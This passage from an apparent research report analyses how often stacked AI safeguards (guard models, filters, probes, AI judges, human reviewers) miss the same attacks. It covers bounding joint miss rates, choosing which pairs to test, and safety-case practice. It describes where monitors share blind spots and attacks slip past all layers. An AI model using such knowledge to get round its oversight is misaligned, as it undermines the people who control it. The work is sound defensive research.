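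Each calculation has to use rates from a single attack. If the developer tests both pairs under both attacks, the upper end is 0.010 for the first attack and 0.020 for the second, so the combined interval is [0, 0.020]. Using the first attack's rate for A and C with the second attack's rate for A and B would give an upper end of 0.010, which is half the correct value.

The range doesn't cover an attack that nobody has tried. When a new attack appears, the developer can first run it against each safeguard separately. If the lowest miss rate stays within the range already used and the same safeguard is still the strongest, the old ranking may be good enough for choosing the next test. If a different safeguard is now the strongest, the developer should redo the ranking. In either case, the developer can't use the old joint miss rates to bound the risk from the new attack, so the upper end goes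 back to the lowest separate miss rate until someone repeats the joint tests.

Changing the protected model affects some safeguards more than others. The guard model and the two filters blocked the same shares of requests on Vicuna and Llama-2, but the probes' shares changed. The aggregator's effect also changed. On one set of identical prompts, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 76% to 54% on Vicuna, while on a similar set for Llama-2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. Pairs that include a probe or an aggregator should therefore be the first to retest.

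Version changes can be hard to notice. In Yang's study, an older Opus model answered 50 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of this was the model name recorded with each call. The older model answered 79% of the dangerous actions in one set of cases and 32% in another, so the change of model could partly explain a difference between the sets. Developers need to record the model name for every call to know when a joint miss rate is out of date.

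Changing the order of the safeguards is also a reason to retest, even if the components stay the same. A safeguard that rewrites the request or adds an instruction changes what later safeguards receive, so Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system.

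## Narrower intervals, better decisions and the cost of measurement

Pinching ranks measurements by how much they narrow the risk interval. But developers usually measure to decide something, such as whether to release a system, and the measurement that could narrow the interval most may not be the most useful for that decision.

Suppose a stack's risk interval is [0, 5%], and the developer will release the system only if the upper end is at most 2%. The developer has time for one joint test. Testing pair X has a 20% chance of lowering the upper end to 0.5%, and testing pair Y has an 80% chance of lowering it to 1.5%. Otherwise the interval stays the same.

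| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction if the test goes well | 90% | 70% |
| Expected width after the test | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Chance of meeting the 2% limit | 20% | 80% |

Y is four times as likely as X to lead to a release, although we would choose X if we pinched each pair to its best result. Y also has the smaller expected width, the average of the two possible widths weighted by their probabilities. X's expected width is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.1%.

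The test with the smallest expected width won't always be the one most likely to lead to a release. If the limit were 1%, only X could lead to a release, although the expected widths would not change. If the limit were 6%, the developer could release the system without either test.

The 20% and 80% are guesses, but they don't have to be accurate. If X has a 20% chance of going well, Y gives a better chance of release when its own chance of going well is above 20%, and a smaller expected interval width when that chance is above about 26%.

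This approach needs a numerical limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets an acceptable frequency for catastrophic accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies instead rely on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Without a limit on the probability of harm, a developer can't calculate the chance of meeting one, so expected interval width may be the best substitute. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it.

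### Width, upper end or ratio?

An interval's width equals its upper end when the lower end is zero, but the two differ once there is enough evidence to raise the lower end. Suppose the baseline is [0.1%, 5%] and there are two possible test results.

| Risk interval | Width | Upper end ÷ lower end | Limit of 2% | Limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1%, 5%] (baseline) | 4.9% | 50 | Undecided | Undecided |
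| [0.1%, 1%] | 0.9% | 10 | Met | Undecided |
| [1%, 5%] | 4.0% | 5 | Undecided | Not met |

The [0.1%, 1%] result is better than [1%, 5%] when judged by width or upper end, but worse when judged by the ratio of the two ends. Which comparison is right depends on the limit used for the decision. The [0.1%, 1%] result settles the decision for a limit of 2%, because the whole interval is below the limit, and [1%, 5%] settles it for a limit of 0.5%, because the whole interval is above the limit.

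The ratio of an interval's upper end to its lower end suits rare events, where an analyst may care more about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million than about whether it is 4% or 5%. But the ratio is infinite when the lower end is zero, as it is after most single joint tests, so it can't rank those tests.

Judging a measurement by the upper end alone ignores the value of discovering that a system is worse than it might have been. For the pressure tank, finding total overlap at the AND gate would leave the upper end at 135 ruptures per million but raise the lower end from 30 to 100, which could be reason enough to stop using the tank.

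### Bounds and decision analysis

Aughenbaugh and Paredis compare probability bounds analysis with decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into parts. Decision analysts first vary each uncertain quantity over its range to see which quantities affect the choice, then assign probability distributions to those that do. If the best option is still unclear, they estimate how much further information would improve the choice.

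In both methods, the analyst checks whether the result could fall on either side of a critical value, which for a safeguard stack is the acceptance limit. If the whole interval lies on one side, more measurement can't change the decision. If the interval crosses the limit, the decision depends on something the analyst doesn't know.

The methods tend to make opposite errors. Varying one quantity at a time can understate the risk. In the earlier stack of A, B and C, dependence in any single pair can raise the miss rate to at most 1% if everything else is independent. With a limit of 2%, an analyst who varied one pair at a time would conclude that dependence doesn't matter, although the true rate could be as high as 5%.

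Probability bounds analysis avoids that error if its inputs are right, but it can give false alarms when its bounds are wider than necessary. If the limit for the pressure tank were 150 ruptures per million, an analyst who used the looser upper bound of 195 from the cut sets, instead of 135, would ask for unnecessary testing. Aughenbaugh and Paredis think false alarms may be the better error when the consequences of failure are severe. In other cases, the harm from delay may outweigh the value of the extra information.

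### What is a test worth?

Value-of-information analysis compares the expected result of the best decision after a test with the expected result of the best decision without it. The difference is the most it is worth paying for the test.

For example, suppose a stack's miss rate is 4% if its safeguards share a certain weakness and 0.5% if they don't, and a test would show which. Releasing the system earns $2 million, minus $1 million for each percentage point of the miss rate. A release therefore loses $2 million if the safeguards share the weakness and gains $1.5 million if they don't. Not releasing the system earns nothing.

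| Probability of shared weakness | Best expected result without the test | Expected result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.8 million (release) | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 43% | About zero (either choice) | $0.86 million | $0.86 million |
| 80% | Zero (don't release) | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |

The test is most valuable when the developer has no clear reason to prefer either choice. The interval's width can't reflect this, because the interval is [0.5%, 4%] in all three rows and the test always narrows it to a single value.

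Decision analysts have a good argument for using probabilities here. A developer who tests Y instead of X is already acting on a view about which results are likely, and putting numbers on that view lets other people challenge it. The width of an interval also doesn't account for the stakes, so a developer who relies on it may spend a lot to learn something that affects no decision.

Analysts who use bounds reply that no evidence favors a 20% chance of a shared weakness over an 80% chance. Aughenbaugh and Paredis object that decision analysts assume people can elicit probabilities perfectly, although doing so is difficult and costly. In their view, the method also confuses lack of knowledge with chance variation. An invented probability would give the test a precise dollar value that the evidence doesn't support.

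A range of probabilities is a reasonable compromise. If the developer can say only that the chance of a shared weakness is between 20% and 80%, the test is worth between $0.3 million and $0.86 million. It is worth running at a cost of $0.2 million but not at $1 million. The developer needs a better estimate of the probability only if the cost falls between $0.3 million and $0.86 million. Iskandar's version of value-of-information analysis is meant for situations like this.

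### Strong dependence can be worth finding

A test that finds total overlap between two safeguards may not narrow the risk interval, but it gives the developer a reason to replace one of them with a safeguard that works differently. This replacement could reduce the actual risk.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling high-impact generative AI, shows why adding safeguards may not be enough. It considers a shared problem, such as a fault in common infrastructure, that affects a fraction γ of cases. If the safeguards miss independently in all other cases, their joint miss rate is at most γ plus the product of their miss rates in those cases.

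Suppose γ is 1% and each safeguard misses 10% of the other cases. The limit is then 2% for two safeguards, 1.1% for three and 1.01% for four. Adding more safeguards can never bring it below 1%, but halving γ would lower the limit for three safeguards from 1.1% to 0.6%.

In Yang's data, the choice of an extra safeguard can matter a lot if escalations to a human count as misses. On that count, 32 of the 560 dangerous actions were missed by all three Claude judges. Adding GPT-5.5 would cut that to 19, while adding the rule layer would cut it to 4, even though the rule layer has a higher miss rate than GPT-5.5 when tested alone. A developer who knew that AI judges share many misses would have had good reason to choose the rule layer. Its advantage nearly disappears if a human stops every escalated action, since adding GPT-5.5 would then leave 5 misses and the rule layer 4.

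*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* applies similar reasoning to research. It argues that researchers should often favor a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if it fails more often. It also argues that developers should proceed more cautiously if all available techniques prove highly correlated. A test that finds strong dependence could therefore affect a release decision or a research budget even if it doesn't narrow the interval.

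### Testing only the pairs that look good

A developer who wants to release a system has an incentive to test the pairs most likely to give a low joint miss rate. If the tests are sound, the resulting upper end of the interval is still valid, but the developer may leave out pairs more likely to give a high rate.

A developer might, for example, omit evidence that raises the lower end of the interval. In the earlier stack of three, joint miss rates of 3% for A–B and 4% for A–C meant that the stack misses at least 2% of harmful cases. A developer who reported only the A–B result could present the interval as [0, 3%], which suggests the true miss rate might be close to zero.

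The number of tests behind the best result also matters. Suppose ten pairs each have a true joint miss rate of 2%, and the developer tests each pair on its own set of 200 harmful cases. There is about a 61% chance that at least one pair shows no more than one joint miss, an apparent rate of 0.5% or less. Someone who saw only that pair would think the stack was much safer than the evidence shows. To allow for ten tests, the developer can report a 99.5% confidence limit for each pair instead of a 95% limit, so that the chance that any of the ten limits is wrong is at most 5%.

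A lenient criterion can also make a dependent pair look independent. Before collecting new answers from the Claude judges, Yang set two criteria for deciding whether a rule–judge pair was close enough to independent. None of the four pairs met the stricter criterion after correction for multiple tests, but all four met the looser one, which required φ to be between −0.30 and 0.30. Yang had also planned to apply the looser criterion to pairs of AI judges, and GPT-5.5 and Sonnet met it despite clear dependence. Yang therefore rejected it and concluded that the study hadn't established independence. Testing a criterion on a pair already known to be dependent is an easy way to check whether it is too lenient.

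Outside assessors don't automatically solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of negative results. If an assessor is allowed to test only the pairs on the developer's list, they can't correct the list when it is misleading.

Publishing the plan before testing would help more. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, recommends stating, in the report or in advance, which results would trigger actions such as redesign or a decision not to release. In a plan for joint tests, the developer could list every pair of safeguards, state which pairs it will test and why, and commit to publishing all the results. It should also specify how it will score escalations, or commit to reporting both ways of scoring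 them, as Yang recommends.

### When the cost of testing makes priorities matter

A developer that can easily run every safeguard on the same actions may not need to choose pairs. Running Yang's five safeguards on the 560 dangerous actions produced 2,800 verdicts, enough to calculate the joint miss rates for all ten pairs, every larger group and the full stack. Testing each pair on a separate set of 560 actions would have taken 11,200 verdicts without measuring the full stack.

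A system in normal use may not produce data on whether its safeguards fail on the same cases. If an input filter blocks a request, the later safeguards usually never see it, so nobody learns whether they would have missed it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures may be impossible to recover if developers don't collect it from the start. One solution is to run every safeguard in the background on a sample of cases and record each verdict, even when an earlier safeguard has blocked the case.

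Even a test that takes few resources may reveal little about a very strong safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that φ is undefined if one safeguard never misses, and they call measuring the dependence of effective safeguards an open problem. It is also hard to predict where φ will be undefined. Before attacking the more cautious of their two models, they recorded a prediction that φ would be undefined for most pairs. The guard model did become too strong to analyze, but attacks on the other six safeguards still succeeded for 5% to 50% of behaviors, and φ was defined for all 21 pairs. A small pilot test is therefore a better way than guessing to find out whether φ will be defined.

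Choosing which dependencies to measure first matters most when joint testing is expensive, as it is with human review. A test that involves people may cost many times as much as one that involves only software.

Suppose testing pair X takes 5 hours of staff time because both safeguards are software, while testing pair Y takes 40 hours because one is a human reviewer. The developer will run the second test only if the first doesn't bring the upper end below 2%. Starting with X takes an average of 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 37 hours, while starting with Y takes 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 hours. If the two results are independent, the chance of release is 84% in either order. A developer who can run both tests should therefore start with X, even though Y is the better choice when only one test is possible.

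Developers can also reduce human review, because the reviewer needs to see only the harmful cases that got past all the software. In Yang's data, the rule layer and the three Claude judges together missed 4 of 560 dangerous actions, or 0.7%. At that rate, a developer would need to run about 7,000 dangerous actions through the software to find 50 that got past it.

The developer could then hide those 50 among 950 harmless actions and ask a person to review all 1,000. At five minutes per action, this would take about 83 hours, compared with 583 hours for all 7,000 dangerous actions. If the person missed 10 of the 50, the estimated miss rate for the whole stack would be 20% of 0.7%, or about 0.14%. This estimate might be too low, because a reviewer who sees one dangerous action in every twenty may be more alert than one who rarely sees any.

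This shortcut works only if the person reviews everything the software lets through. In many stacks, people see only the cases a safeguard escalates. The developer would then have to test the reviewers on those cases, such as the 47 dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 escalated.

### Current guidance on safety cases and risk management

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories recognize the importance of continuously assessing how well their risk mitigations work.

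According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers following the Code should also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for uncertainty about the mitigations, including the chance that someone gets around them. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out.

Such a margin could reasonably allow for unknown dependence between safeguards, but one set by rule of thumb might be far too small. If a developer multiplied A's and B's miss rates to get 0.5% and then doubled that for safety, the estimate would be 1%, but the joint miss rate could be as high as 5%. The Code also lets developers express risk in words, such as "moderate", which may not show what the developer assumed about dependence.

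Another common recommendation is to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues consider the guidance on including risk analysis in safety cases underdeveloped. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that most safety-case analyses for advanced AI are qualitative. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms a decision.

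Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to influence design from the start of development until a system is retired. That would make joint tests more useful, because a developer who finds a shared weakness early can still choose different safeguards. Feakins and colleagues also describe a principle from British safety regulation, under which companies reduce risk until further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Joint miss rates would help companies apply this principle, because a company can't judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost without knowing how many of the cases the existing safeguards miss it would catch.

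*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both with and without their safeguards, because neither result alone is enough for a deployment decision. Comparing the two can show how much the safeguards help in total but not which of them miss the same cases, so a developer would still need to record each safeguard's verdict separately.

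Testing how a risk estimate changes under different assumptions about dependence doesn't appear to be standard practice. Ziosi and colleagues list capturing interdependencies in risk models as an open problem, but their survey isn't exhaustive, so some guidance may already call for such a test. Two research proposals from 2026 come closer to this. Srivastava's R-BED doesn't assume independence by default, and *SAGE* treats the share of cases with a common cause of failure as something developers should measure.
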